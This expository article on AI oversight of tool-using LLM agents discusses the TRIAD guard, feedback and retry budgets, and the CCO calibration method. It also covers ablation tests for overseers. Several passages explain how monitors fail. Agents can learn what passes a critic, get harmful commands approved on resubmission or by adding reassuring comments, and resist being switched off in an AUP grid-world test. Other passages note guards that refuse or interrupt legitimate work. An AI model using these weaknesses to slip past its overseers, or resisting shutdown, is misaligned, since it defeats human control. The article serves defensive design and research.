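The task agent usually knows more about the job than the overseer does, so it is often better placed to find an alternative that still gets the job done. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* tests a framework called TRIAD that works this way. Before each tool call, a guard model with nine billion parameters reads the user's request, the history, the agent's plan and the list of tools. It writes a short analysis and ends with one of three decisions:

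- "Proceed" lets the action run.
- "Update" sends the analysis to the agent, which revises its plan and submits it for another check.
- "Refuse" makes the agent explain that it won't do the task, and ends the run.

The guard makes at most K checks at each step. With K = 3, it can check the original proposal and two revisions. If the third check still requires an update, the run ends without executing the action.

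The main tests used legitimate tasks with instructions planted by an outsider, either in the request or in a tool's output. An attack counted as successful if the agent ever selected the attacker's tool, even if it backed out later. The table gives averages over four agents and both kinds of attack. The untrained guard is the same model before it was trained on examples of good feedback.

| Overseer | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Runs in which the agent refused |
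|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.45% | 28.45% | 5% |
| TRIAD with the untrained guard | 5.5% | 26.4% | 57% |
| TRIAD with the trained guard | 10.42% | 68.60% | 20% |

The trained guard cut successful attacks by a factor of seven and more than doubled the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed. The untrained guard stopped more attacks, but mostly by ending the task. Training taught the guard to ask for revisions where it had previously refused. This greatly increased task completion, but nearly twice as many attacks succeeded than before training. The extra revisions may not explain the whole increase, because training also changed how the guard judged each action.

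Of 1,885 requests for an update, 93.4% led to a decision to proceed or refuse after one more revision, 4.1% did so after two, and 2.5% reached the limit. The paper bases its choice of K = 3 on these figures but does not compare attack success at different values of K. A quick decision may be wrong, so the figures cannot show whether the second and third proposals were more dangerous than the first. They do suggest that a limit of two checks would keep most of the benefit. Because each check takes time, TRIAD also raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

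### How much feedback helps

Results for similar systems vary widely. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that returning feedback instead of stopping the task reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and that agents under attack completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks. The TRIAD paper compared the two systems using one agent and attacks planted in tool outputs. The agent completed 16% of tasks with ToolSafe and 62% with TRIAD, while 10% of attacks succeeded with ToolSafe and 6% with TRIAD. The paper notes that ToolSafe gives the agent only a general hint to try something safer. TRIAD's developers ran this comparison against a rival system, but it is plausible that an agent needs to know what was wrong in order to fix it.

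Mou and colleagues also found that feedback made the agents' outputs more varied, which they regard as useful exploration. This variety helps the agent find a safe alternative, but it also means the critic has to judge more unusual actions.

*OSGuard* tested feedback on 45 ordinary computer tasks with no attacker. Each task had a safe solution and a tempting but damaging shortcut, such as clearing someone's entire browsing history when they had asked to remove only the YouTube entries. The guardrail allowed at most two retries. Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the retry limit ended the other two. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded.

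The effect was small partly because the guardrail often failed to recognize the shortcuts, which left the agent with little feedback to learn from. The guardrail judged about 80% of actions correctly across the whole benchmark, but only 50% of those from tasks with a built-in shortcut.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared advice with enforcement, both based on a language model's prediction of what an action would lead to. When agents doing digital office tasks received the prediction only as advice, they changed their action around nine times in ten. But safety improved in at most a fifth of the cases measured, and in none for one agent. A designer therefore shouldn't take a changed action as a sign that the feedback worked.

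With enforcement, the guardrail blocked actions it predicted would be dangerous and made the agent revise them. Safety scores on the office tasks rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100 for all four agents, though three of them completed less of their work. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Compared with having no guardrail, enforcement used 6.3 times as many tokens on the office tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

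Some of the safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions, so at least part of the benefit came from making the agent stop and reconsider, regardless of the explanation's content. In the TRIAD comparison, specific feedback made the biggest difference to how many legitimate tasks the agent completed. An overseer may be able to prevent much of the harm without explaining its objections in detail, but its agents will probably complete fewer legitimate tasks.

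### What retries add up to

Suppose half of an agent's proposals are harmful, perhaps because an attacker has planted instructions in a file. The critic approves 5% of the harmful proposals and 80% of the safe ones, and the overseer runs the first proposal that passes. For now, assume each new proposal is drawn independently from the same source.

On any one attempt, the chance that a harmful action runs is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. The chance that a safe one runs is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The critic rejects the proposal in the remaining 57.5% of cases, and the agent tries again. The total chance of harm over K attempts is

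2.5% × (1 + 0.575 + 0.575² + … + 0.575^(K−1))

| Proposals allowed (K) | Harmful action runs | Safe action runs | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 63.0% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 76.2% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 93.7% | 0.4% |

Allowing three proposals nearly doubles the chance of harm, but that chance can never exceed 2.5 / 42.5, or 5.9%, however many retries the designer allows. This is because the agent stops at the first approved action, and one in 17 approved actions is harmful whether it comes early or late. The same limit protects a satisficer.

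The overseer would lose this protection if it collected all K proposals and ran the highest-scoring one. The chance of harm could then reach 7% with three proposals, 22% with ten and 53% with thirty.

The limit applies to one step at a time. If a task needs ten approved actions from the same contaminated source, and one in 17 such actions is harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is 45%. Lowering K does not help, because fewer actions pass but those that do are no safer.

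Existing guard models can be much less accurate than the critic in this example. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several of them judge individual actions. ToolSafe's guard model approved 94.4% of safe actions but also 25.3% of unsafe ones. If half of all proposals were harmful, an agent using it would run a harmful action 13% of the time with one proposal and 20% with three. The rate would approach 21% as the number of proposals increased.

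Its verdicts on unsafe actions were also unstable, with a flip rate of 8.6%, compared with 0.7% on safe actions. An agent could therefore get a harmful command approved by submitting it again. An overseer should store its verdict on each command and reuse it if the agent proposes the same command in the same state.

### When feedback teaches the agent what passes

The 5.9% ceiling assumes that the agent learns nothing from a rejection. But feedback is meant to change the next proposal. The agent may learn what makes a plan dangerous and propose a safer one, or it may learn what the critic objects to and propose an equally harmful plan that avoids those objections.

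Suppose good feedback reduces the share of harmful proposals from 50% on the first attempt to 20% on the second and 10% on the third, while the critic's accuracy stays the same. Alternatively, suppose half the proposals remain harmful, but the chance that the critic approves a harmful one rises from 5% to 20% to 50% over the three attempts.

| Effect of feedback, with three proposals allowed | Harmful action runs | Safe action runs | Nothing passes |
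|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 76.2% | 19.0% |
| The plans become safer | 3.2% | 91.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful plans become better at passing | 15.4% | 74.5% | 10.1% |

When harmful plans get better at passing, the chance of harm is more than three times what it would be without feedback, and far above the supposed ceiling of 5.9%. In the extreme case, the agent would get a harmful action approved every time its first proposal was rejected. The total chance of harm would then be 60%, with 2.5% from first proposals and 57.5% from later ones.

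If the critic favors commands with reassuring comments, an agent that is trying to be helpful will add a reassuring comment to a harmful deletion, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how this can happen in a system where one model rewrites an agent's prompt and another grades the rewrites. The writing model gets at most three attempts and keeps the grader's objections to its earlier drafts in its conversation history. This is deliberate, but the paper acknowledges that it also allows the loop to converge on prompts that satisfy the grader without being better. The cap limits how long the writer can learn from the grader within one round, but if the agent remembers the objections from one step to the next, the learning continues across the whole task.

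A designer can make this less likely by choosing what the feedback contains. An agent told "This directory contains links to live project folders" learns a fact about the server and will probably write a safer command, while one told "Your command scored 0.62 and needs 0.70" learns only about the critic. Feedback about exact rules is safer still. *LEANGUARD* can return the rule that failed, the evidence and a plain-language hint, such as asking a customer to confirm an exchange. An agent that learns to pass such a check has learned to obey the rule, which is an improvement in the behavior the rule covers.

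Another precaution is to start each revision from a fresh copy of the agent and give it the relevant fact, but not the whole list of past objections. The copy may repeat some mistakes, which makes this slightly less efficient.

### Which design to use

When an overseer writes its own replacement actions, the designer controls where the candidates come from and knows exactly how many there are. The critic's objections also stay hidden from the task agent, which may be following an attacker's instructions. These advantages make the design a good choice for narrow, well-understood actions, such as reducing a payment or moving a log file. It is a poor choice when the right replacement depends on what the agent was trying to do.

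Feedback suits open-ended work better and is already widely used. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually either finds a safer way to proceed on its own or asks the user. But feedback gives the designer less control over the search, because the agent decides what to try next and each explanation can make its next attempt less like an ordinary, independent draft.

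A designer can combine the two designs by first offering a short list of tested repairs, then allowing a small number of revisions, and counting both towards the same budget. With separate budgets, an agent that has used up its revisions could trigger another search by the overseer.

### A specification

The specification below assumes that a person is available to take over and that waiting is safe. A system such as a moving car needs a tested recovery procedure in the sixth step instead of a question.

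1. Apply fixed rules before any critic. List the actions that must never run and enforce the list outside the model. Claude Code has two kinds of rule for this. Anthropic explains that an organization's softer rules work inside the classifier, where an exception added by a developer can override them. Its hard deny rules block an action before the classifier is consulted, and nobody can override them. Every revision should go through these rules again from the beginning, however small the change.

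2. Fix the candidate source. Use a tested repair if one fits. Otherwise, ask the task agent or a trusted LLM for a revision, giving it the user's request and the relevant facts about the system. Leave out text from web pages or files that may have caused the bad proposal. Claude Code also has a separate probe that scans tool outputs before the agent reads them. According to Anthropic, the probe adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. Cleaner inputs reduce the share of harmful proposals, so they reduce the harm at every value of K.

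3. Allow three proposals per step, including the original, unless tests support a different number. Count the overseer's own repairs, and reuse the stored verdict for any command that has already failed. If harmful actions are irreversible, start with one proposal and no retries.

4. Stop at the first candidate that passes. Set the passing score in advance and don't lower it when candidates fail. Once one passes, don't keep looking for another with a higher score.

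5. Check the chosen action once with a different critic. This critic should use a different model or different evidence, such as a dry run of the command, and should never send feedback to the agent. If it rejects the action, go straight to the fallback. Another retry would turn the second critic into a target for the search as well.

6. Fall back to a person when the budget runs out. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail that has used up its retries permanently blocks the tool call and alerts a person. It passes on the complete history and all the feedback it gave, so the person can see what the agent already tried.

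7. Limit the whole task as well as each step. Divide the acceptable chance of harm per task by the chance per intervention, and hand over to a person once the overseer has intervened that many times.

8. Log every candidate, including the rejected ones. Record its source, attempt number, scores and feedback, along with the versions of the models, the action that ran and what happened afterwards. Tell the task agent about any substitution.

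The second critic is worth adding only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the retry example without learning, three proposals gave a 4.8% chance of harm. If the second critic independently approves 5% of harmful actions and 80% of safe ones, it reduces this chance to 0.24%. Safe actions then run 61% of the time instead of 76%, so the overseer asks a person more often. But if the second critic approves half of the harmful actions that got past the first, the chance of harm is still 2.4%. Critics that use the same model with different prompts may well share that many errors.

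These figures also limit how many times the overseer can intervene in a task. If a designer accepts a 1% chance of harm per task, a risk of 0.24% per intervention allows four interventions. At 2.4%, a single intervention exceeds the accepted risk, so the overseer should only block or ask.

Counting interventions still misses harm that builds up through actions that each look acceptable. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to that workspace. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file.

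DreamGuard estimates the immediate danger of each action and the risk that the steps so far are leading to harm. It combines the first estimate with a running average of the second. It blocks an action if the immediate danger is high, and holds it if the combined risk is high. In tests on long tasks that ended badly, it stepped in before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. An overseer can use a score like this to end a task early, but should not use it to rank replacement actions.

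A designer can use the attempt numbers in the log to check whether feedback is teaching the agent what gets approved. This involves having people judge a sample of approved actions from first, second and third attempts, then comparing the share that were harmful in each group. If the harmful share rises with each attempt, the retry arithmetic no longer holds, and the designer should allow fewer attempts or make the feedback less specific.

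On the server with the full disk, the agent first proposes deleting the backups, and a fixed rule rejects this. The overseer replies that the folder holds the only copies. The agent then proposes deleting "test-env-old". The critic approves, but the second check, a dry run that follows links, shows that the command would remove live project files. The overseer then sends the administrator both commands and the list of linked folders, and leaves the disk as it is instead of asking for a third proposal.

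## Adjusting caution from observed outcomes

Any limit a designer sets in advance, such as three proposals per step, can prove too loose or too strict once the overseer is in use. If the critic's error rate is unknown, the overseer can instead become more cautious after harmful actions and less cautious after harmless ones. Overman and Bayati (2026) propose such a method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They prove that it holds the long-run rate of harmful actions to a target the designer chooses. The proof doesn't require an estimate of the critics' errors, but someone has to notice the harm. Even then, harmful actions can continue at the target rate.

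### Penalizing differences from a safe action

In CCO, the task agent rates the usefulness of several candidate actions, which always include a safe baseline action, such as asking a person. A group of critics, which can be weaker models than the task agent, then scores these candidates but cannot add new ones. The penalty for a candidate a is the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline action b:

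Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(b)| + … + |q_K(a) − q_K(b)|

Here q₁ to q_K are the scores from the K critics. CCO runs the candidate with the highest value of

U(a) − λ·Δ(a)

where U is usefulness and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. On the server with the full disk, three critics might give these scores:

| Candidate | Usefulness | Critics' scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the administrator (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
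| Compress old logs | 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Delete "test-env-old" | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.1 |

CCO deletes the directory if λ is below 0.33, compresses the logs if λ is between 0.33 and 2.5, and asks the administrator if λ is 2.5 or more.

The penalty applies to safety scores above the baseline's as well as those below, so an inflated score doesn't help an action win as it does in best-of-N. The search can still go wrong, because it favors useful actions whose scores are close to the baseline's, whether or not they are safe.

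### Where the penalty comes from

The penalty is adapted from Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli designed to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid (*Conservative Agency*, 2019). In their example, a factory robot with a badly specified goal breaks expensive equipment. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue a variety of goals will tend to avoid such damage, even if none of those goals is the right one.

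An AUP agent estimates how well it could achieve each of a set of extra goals after taking an action and after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences, divides by a scaling term, multiplies by λ and subtracts the result from its reward. The penalty includes gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In tests on small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects.

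In one of the tests, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled the off-switch. An agent using a version of AUP that compared only the next step disabled the switch and failed the test. Disabling the switch made little difference one step later, so the penalty was only 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would have given a penalty of 250. With a version that simulated nine steps ahead, the agent did not disable the switch. CCO's critics could make the same mistake if they evaluated only a command's immediate result.

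Turner and colleagues set λ by hand and suggest lowering it until the agent gets useful work done. CCO replaces the extra goals with any scores the designer has and adjusts λ automatically.

### Raising and lowering λ

The adjustment rule comes from conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, developed for systems that act on unreliable predictions. After each action, CCO sets

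new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a violation (an outcome the designer wants to limit) and 0 for a clean step, though it can also be a fraction. α is the target violation rate, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 5%, one violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean steps offset the increase from one violation.

If λ ends up where it started, exactly one step in twenty was a violation. In general, after n steps,

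violation rate = α + (total change in λ) / (η × n)

The rate can therefore stay above the target only if λ keeps rising. But there is a safe threshold, L, above which CCO always chooses the baseline. Those steps are clean, so λ can exceed L by at most one step. If λ starts at λ₀, this gives Overman and Bayati's theorem:

violation rate ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

It holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, under these assumptions:

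- The numbers of possible situations and actions are finite.
- The baseline is always available and never causes a loss.
- Every other candidate has a penalty above zero.
- CCO learns the exact loss immediately after each action.
- λ starts no higher than L + η.

### How slowly the guarantee takes effect

With a safe threshold of 1, a start at 0 and a step size of 0.1, the last term of the bound after 100 steps is (10 + 1)/100, or 11 percentage points. A designer who asked for 5% is therefore guaranteed only at most 16%. Bringing the bound within one point of the target takes 1,100 steps.

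The bound is close to what can happen. In a worst case based on one from Overman and Bayati, the only alternative to the baseline is a harmful action that is more useful by 1 and has a penalty of 1. CCO runs it 11 times in a row before λ passes 1. After that, CCO chooses the baseline except when λ falls below 1, which happens once every 20 steps and leads it to run the harmful action again. The first 100 steps include 15 violations.

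Starting λ at L + η, or 1.1 in this example, prevents the initial run of violations. The extra term in the bound is then zero, so the violation rate never exceeds 5%. The drawback is a cautious start, since λ needs 220 clean steps to fall to zero. A designer who doesn't know L can guess high, because CCO chooses only the baseline until λ falls below L.

Starting with a high λ doesn't prevent the later repetitions, because CCO treats the target as an allowance. Clean steps lower λ even when CCO has only chosen the baseline. For example, asking the administrator twenty times gives no evidence about whether deleting a directory is safe, but it makes CCO more likely to delete one.

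A long clean record can also push λ too low. If λ starts at 0, a thousand clean steps lower it to −5, and it then takes 53 violations in a row to bring it back to 0. A negative λ also rewards actions for differing from the baseline. The designer should therefore not let λ fall below 0.

A larger step size shortens the wait but makes behavior less steady. With η = 1, the extra term after 100 steps is only 2 points, but a single violation raises λ by 0.95, almost all the way from no penalty to the safe threshold. A step size that is too small can be dangerous when conditions change quickly. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a crowded area, using recorded pedestrian movements. Only the smallest of the four step sizes led to a collision.

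### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by harming or deceiving others. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of about five options. Five critics based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games don't let players do nothing, so the baseline was the option with the fewest ethical violations. Only violations beyond that minimum counted as losses. λ started at 0 and the step size was 0.1. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

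| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | *Pendragon Rising*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| CCO, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| CCO, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| CCO, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

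Violation rates were at most 1.2 percentage points above their targets, even though λ started at zero. With the 15% target, reward did not fall in the first game but fell by about a fifth in the second. Violation rates also stayed close to their targets in a software-engineering test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations in the games, and its counts determined the baseline. The results therefore show that CCO can control the number of violations a model counts, which may differ from the number a person would count.

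Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with a fixed λ in a grid world where the number of animals an agent could harm changed with the seasons. Both had violation rates of about 23%, but CCO earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed λ. In one pair of sample runs, CCO did less harm in summer but more in winter, and slightly more overall (116 against 107). A step counted as one violation however many animals it harmed, so CCO treated harming one animal the same as harming ten. A designer who cares about severity should use a loss that increases with the amount of harm.

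### When nobody notices the harm

CCO treats unnoticed harm as a clean step and lowers λ. If people notice only half of all violations, a 5% target limits the noticed rate to about 5% but the true rate only to about 10%. Late reports also weaken the guarantee. Overman and Bayati prove that if every loss becomes known within D steps, the bound after n steps rises by D/n. A 50-step delay therefore adds 50 percentage points to the bound after 100 steps. Consistent bias in the reports persists over time, although random mistakes average out.

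If checking every action is impractical, people can check a random sample. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a rule that updates only after a check and divides the step size by the probability of checking. If people check one action in ten, each violation they find raises λ by 0.95 and each clean result lowers it by 0.05. The average change is the same as with full checking, but λ moves in larger jumps.

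The outcomes of executed actions may never become known. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that at each step either gives its own set of likely answers or asks for the correct one. It never finds out whether the sets it gave contained the correct answer. An overseer is in a similar position if it learns only from cases it hands to a person.

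Over T steps, their algorithm asks at random in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% of 1,000 steps or 1% of a million. The guaranteed gap from the target shrinks at the same rate, so taking a thousand times as many steps reduces it only to a tenth, while CCO's extra term would fall to a thousandth.

### Unsafe baselines and rare disasters

If the baseline causes violations 8% of the time, CCO cannot meet a 5% target by falling back on it. λ keeps rising until CCO always chooses the baseline, and the rate settles at 8%. This could happen on a server if the baseline is to halt and halting partway through a database move loses records. Lekeufack and colleagues' theorem does allow for a baseline that takes several steps to become safe, as when a robot needs time to change course. Counting only avoidable harm, as in the text games, stops λ from rising in response to harm that no candidate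 could prevent, but that harm still happens.

A long-run average also doesn't show when violations happen or how bad each one is. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract limits errors to 5% of the answers its medical assistant releases. A cluster of errors in the first weeks breaches the contract, no matter how good the later answers are.

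The system withholds answers until it has enough evidence that releasing them would stay within the limit. It continuously tests a range of confidence thresholds and uses the most permissive one that has passed. This requires an automatic checker that also grades withheld answers. An overseer could get similar evidence by running candidate commands on a disposable copy of the server.

CCO treats a disaster as one more violation and raises λ only afterwards. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well. An action that could destroy the only backup needs a fixed rule against it rather than a target rate.

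### Harmful actions that look like the baseline

For the baseline to beat a candidate, λ must be at least

(U(a) − U(b)) / Δ(a)

The safe threshold L is the largest value of this ratio over all candidates and situations. In the disk example, the ratio is 0.73 for deleting the directory and 2.5 for compressing the logs, so CCO rules out the harmful action first.

But suppose the critics don't know about the links and give the deletion nearly the same scores as asking the administrator, for a total penalty of only 0.1. The deletion's ratio is then 8, and CCO rules out compressing the logs at a much lower λ than it needs to stop the deletion. If the scores match exactly, the penalty is zero and no value of λ can stop the deletion. This breaks the theorem's third assumption.

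*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) argues that recalibrating a score cannot separate cases that have the same score. Separating them requires better information, which a critic could get, for example, from a dry run that follows links. Pessimistic scoring helps only if the uncertainty estimate is higher for the cases the score gets wrong.

Adding candidates can raise L but never lower it, because L is the largest ratio in the pool. If a wider search adds a useful but harmful action with a ratio of 8 to a pool whose largest ratio was 2.5, the extra term after 100 steps rises from 26 points to 81, which makes the guarantee practically worthless. A wider search is also more likely to find such an action, because CCO selects for usefulness and a low penalty. The text games had only about five options per step, so those results don't show how CCO would perform with thirty. CCO still needs a separate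 limit on the number of candidates.

### Choosing a target rate

A designer can start from the number of acceptable mistakes. If an overseer intervenes 200 times a year and people can easily repair two mistakes, the target is 1%. However, if λ starts at 0, with a safe threshold of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the bound on the mistake rate after 200 steps is 6.5%, or 13 mistakes. Lowering the target does not shorten the initial period, so a low target needs a high starting λ. With a target of zero, λ never falls, and the same settings allow at most 11 mistakes ever.

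A single limit on the violation rate for all actions can hide frequent violations among the most dangerous ones. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied the separate fields in LLM agents' tool calls, such as the text of an email. Fields that set where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of the total. If all the violations fell in these fields, a 1% limit across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of them.

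The method set a separate limit for each kind of field, using labeled examples. The lowest limit that n examples can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Passwords and other credentials were so rare that their lowest supportable limit averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. The method therefore had to pool them with other high-risk fields.

An overseer can keep a separate λ and target for each kind of action. Each λ then adjusts more slowly because it is based on fewer outcomes. Moving log files is common and easy to undo, so a 5% target may be reasonable. For rare actions that are hard to undo, the overseer should block the action or ask.

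### Adjusting N or the retry budget

The same rule could set the number of candidates, N. Neither Overman and Bayati nor Lekeufack and colleagues tested this, but the proof requires only a single setting that is safe at one end of its range. In one of Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations, the rule adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt and kept a robot's average rate of failed grasps within its 5% target.

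For an overseer, let x be a running number and let N be x rounded down. If x is below 1, the overseer uses the fallback action. After each intervention,

new x = x + η × (α − loss)

With η = 1 and α = 5%, a clean intervention raises x by 0.05 and a harmful one lowers it by 0.95. If x starts at 1 and the fallback is safe, the harm rate after n interventions is at most 5% plus 1/n. The designer should cap x at the largest N that passed offline tests, so that a long run of clean interventions cannot raise x enough to allow a bigger search.

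In the earlier disk example, 1% of drafts were harmful and always beat the harmless ones. With a 5% target, the rule would move N mostly between 5 and 6. But when a harmful choice counted ten times as much as a good one, the best N was 3, which corresponds to a target of about 3%. The designer still has to work out which target to set, because the rule only finds the N that meets it.

For a retry budget, x would set the number of proposals allowed per step. In the earlier example, even a single proposal carried a 2.5% chance of harm. To meet a 1% target, the rule would have to use the fallback about 60% of the time and allow one proposal the rest of the time.

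Researchers already set similar limits offline for reasoning models. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses held-out questions to decide when a model should stop reasoning for a given tolerated error rate. With a correction for the small sample, errors on new questions stayed within that rate, but many runs without the correction exceeded it. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses a fixed token budget, certified in this way, as the baseline for more complicated stopping rules.

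An overseer could combine the two approaches by starting with an N that passed offline tests and reducing it automatically after harmful outcomes. It could then return to the tested value after a period without harmful outcomes, but raising N above that value would require new tests.

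## Testing whether the overseer does more good than harm

An overseer can stay within every limit on its search and still make a system worse than having no overseer. A designer can check this by running the same tasks with the overseer, without it, and with simpler versions of it. The simpler versions show whether checking, replacing or searching causes the result.

### The comparison test

| Version | What runs when the critic rejects a proposal | What the difference from the row above shows |
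|---|---|---|
| No overseer | The proposal itself | |
| Blocking only | Nothing | Whether the checks help |
| One replacement | A single draft, without any selection by score | Whether replacing actions helps |
| Full search | The action the overseer would choose in use | Whether selecting by the critic's score helps |
| Ideal selector | The candidate with the best true outcome, or the fallback if none is good | How much a perfect critic could add |

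The ideal selector can exist only in a test, because it requires the outcome of every candidate. The designer can get these outcomes by running each candidate on its own disposable copy of the server.

1. Collect tasks from records of real use, including many in which the task agent does nothing wrong. Add some with known traps, such as an old directory full of links, and report their results separately.
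2. Start every version from the same saved state and run each task several times, because LLM agents behave differently from run to run. For example, Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, ran 100 coding tasks three times with their guardrails and three times without, using a fresh copy of the same files each time.
3. Run the one-replacement version twice with different random drafts. The gap between the two results shows how much of any other difference could be chance.
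4. Judge the results by a measure the overseer never used. On a server, this could mean comparing the files before and after, restoring the backups, and asking a person who doesn't know which version ran.
5. Record harmful actions, safely completed tasks and requests for human help. If the retry budget runs out, count the task as unfinished, as *OSGuard* does.
6. Repeat the full search at several levels of search power and compare the critic's average score with the true outcome.

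The table shows the last step for the server with the full disk. As before, 20% of drafts are good, 79% useless and 1% harmful, and one harmful command cancels out ten good ones. The critic scores useless commands 0.2, good ones 0.8 and harmful ones 1.

| Candidates | Critic's average score | True value of full search | True value of ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
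| 14 | 0.80 | −0.48 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.85 | −1.86 | 1.00 |

The score rises throughout the table, but the true value peaks at 3 candidates, the hacking threshold. The ideal selector keeps improving, so the larger pools contain good commands that the critic fails to pick. If the ideal selector had also done badly, the designer would need a better source of candidates.

### Why the simpler versions are worth running

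Without tests that separate the overseer's parts, a designer can credit the wrong one. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own company's guardrail on 400 tool-use scenarios with four LLMs. The agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs without a guardrail, 7.7% when the guardrail checked each tool call before it ran, and 7.1% when the agent could also revise a blocked plan. The checks accounted for most of the improvement, and the extra gain from revision could easily have been chance.

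A separate test on written answers shows why the final measure has to be independent of the evaluator that guides the corrections. A safety-tuned model rewrote failing answers using an evaluator's feedback, and 96.9% then passed the same evaluator, compared with 49.1% when the original model tried again. But a different judge scored the rewritten answers 22.3% lower on usefulness than the originals.

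Blocking can also help the task succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which simple rules that blocked certain tool calls increased both safety and task success. The blocked calls would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. A searching overseer has to do better than rules like these to justify its extra risk.

Selecting answers by a critic's score can do more good than harm. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used a critic to choose among answers that a basic verifier had already accepted. The critic's choices solved 42.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 33.5% for a naive choice and 44.0% for the best possible choice. The critic beat the naive choice in all six repetitions of the experiment.

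### Counting rescues and disruptions

An average can hide the tasks an overseer ruins. Vasudev and colleagues therefore match each task's result without intervention to its result with intervention. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the overseer, r the share of those failures it rescues, and d the share of successes it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

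The overseer helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the agent's failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures the overseer rescues, and d is the share of successes it disrupts. In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. The critic's interventions rescued 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so the failure rate had to exceed 82% for them to help. At these rates, the expected gain in the success rate is 4.5 percentage points. In the full run of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points.

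On question-answering tasks, where the agents failed only 30% to 43% of the time, no version of the intervention did better than leaving them alone. Vasudev and colleagues also tested one agent with random interruptions, as frequent as the critic's. The agent succeeded 57% of the time alone, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interruptions, so most of the damage came from interrupting at all. Whenever intervention turned a success into a failure on these tasks, the agent had been interrupted in the first two steps.

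A pilot of 50 tasks is small for estimating the disruption rate. If the agent succeeds at only 11% of them, each round provides only five or six successes for the estimate. The formula also treats all failures alike, so a designer should count harmful actions separately.

### A critic that did worse than chance

*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the template for comparing a critic with unguided choice, though it studies automated machine learning, not safety. In its experiments, a program looks for the best way to build a predictive model from a table of data, trying one configuration at a time and keeping the best so far. An LLM critic reads the results and recommends what to try next.

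The experiment compared the critic with a random search, a second random search with a different seed, and an ideal selector that always picked the untried configuration with the best validation result. Each method could try 8 of the same 96 configurations. The final measure was AUC on test data that no method had used during the search. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

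With an 8-billion-parameter critic, the search did worse than random search on 7 of 8 datasets. The largest drop in AUC was 0.245, from about 0.93 to 0.68. There was little to gain, since even a well-informed search rule improved on random search by only about 0.005.

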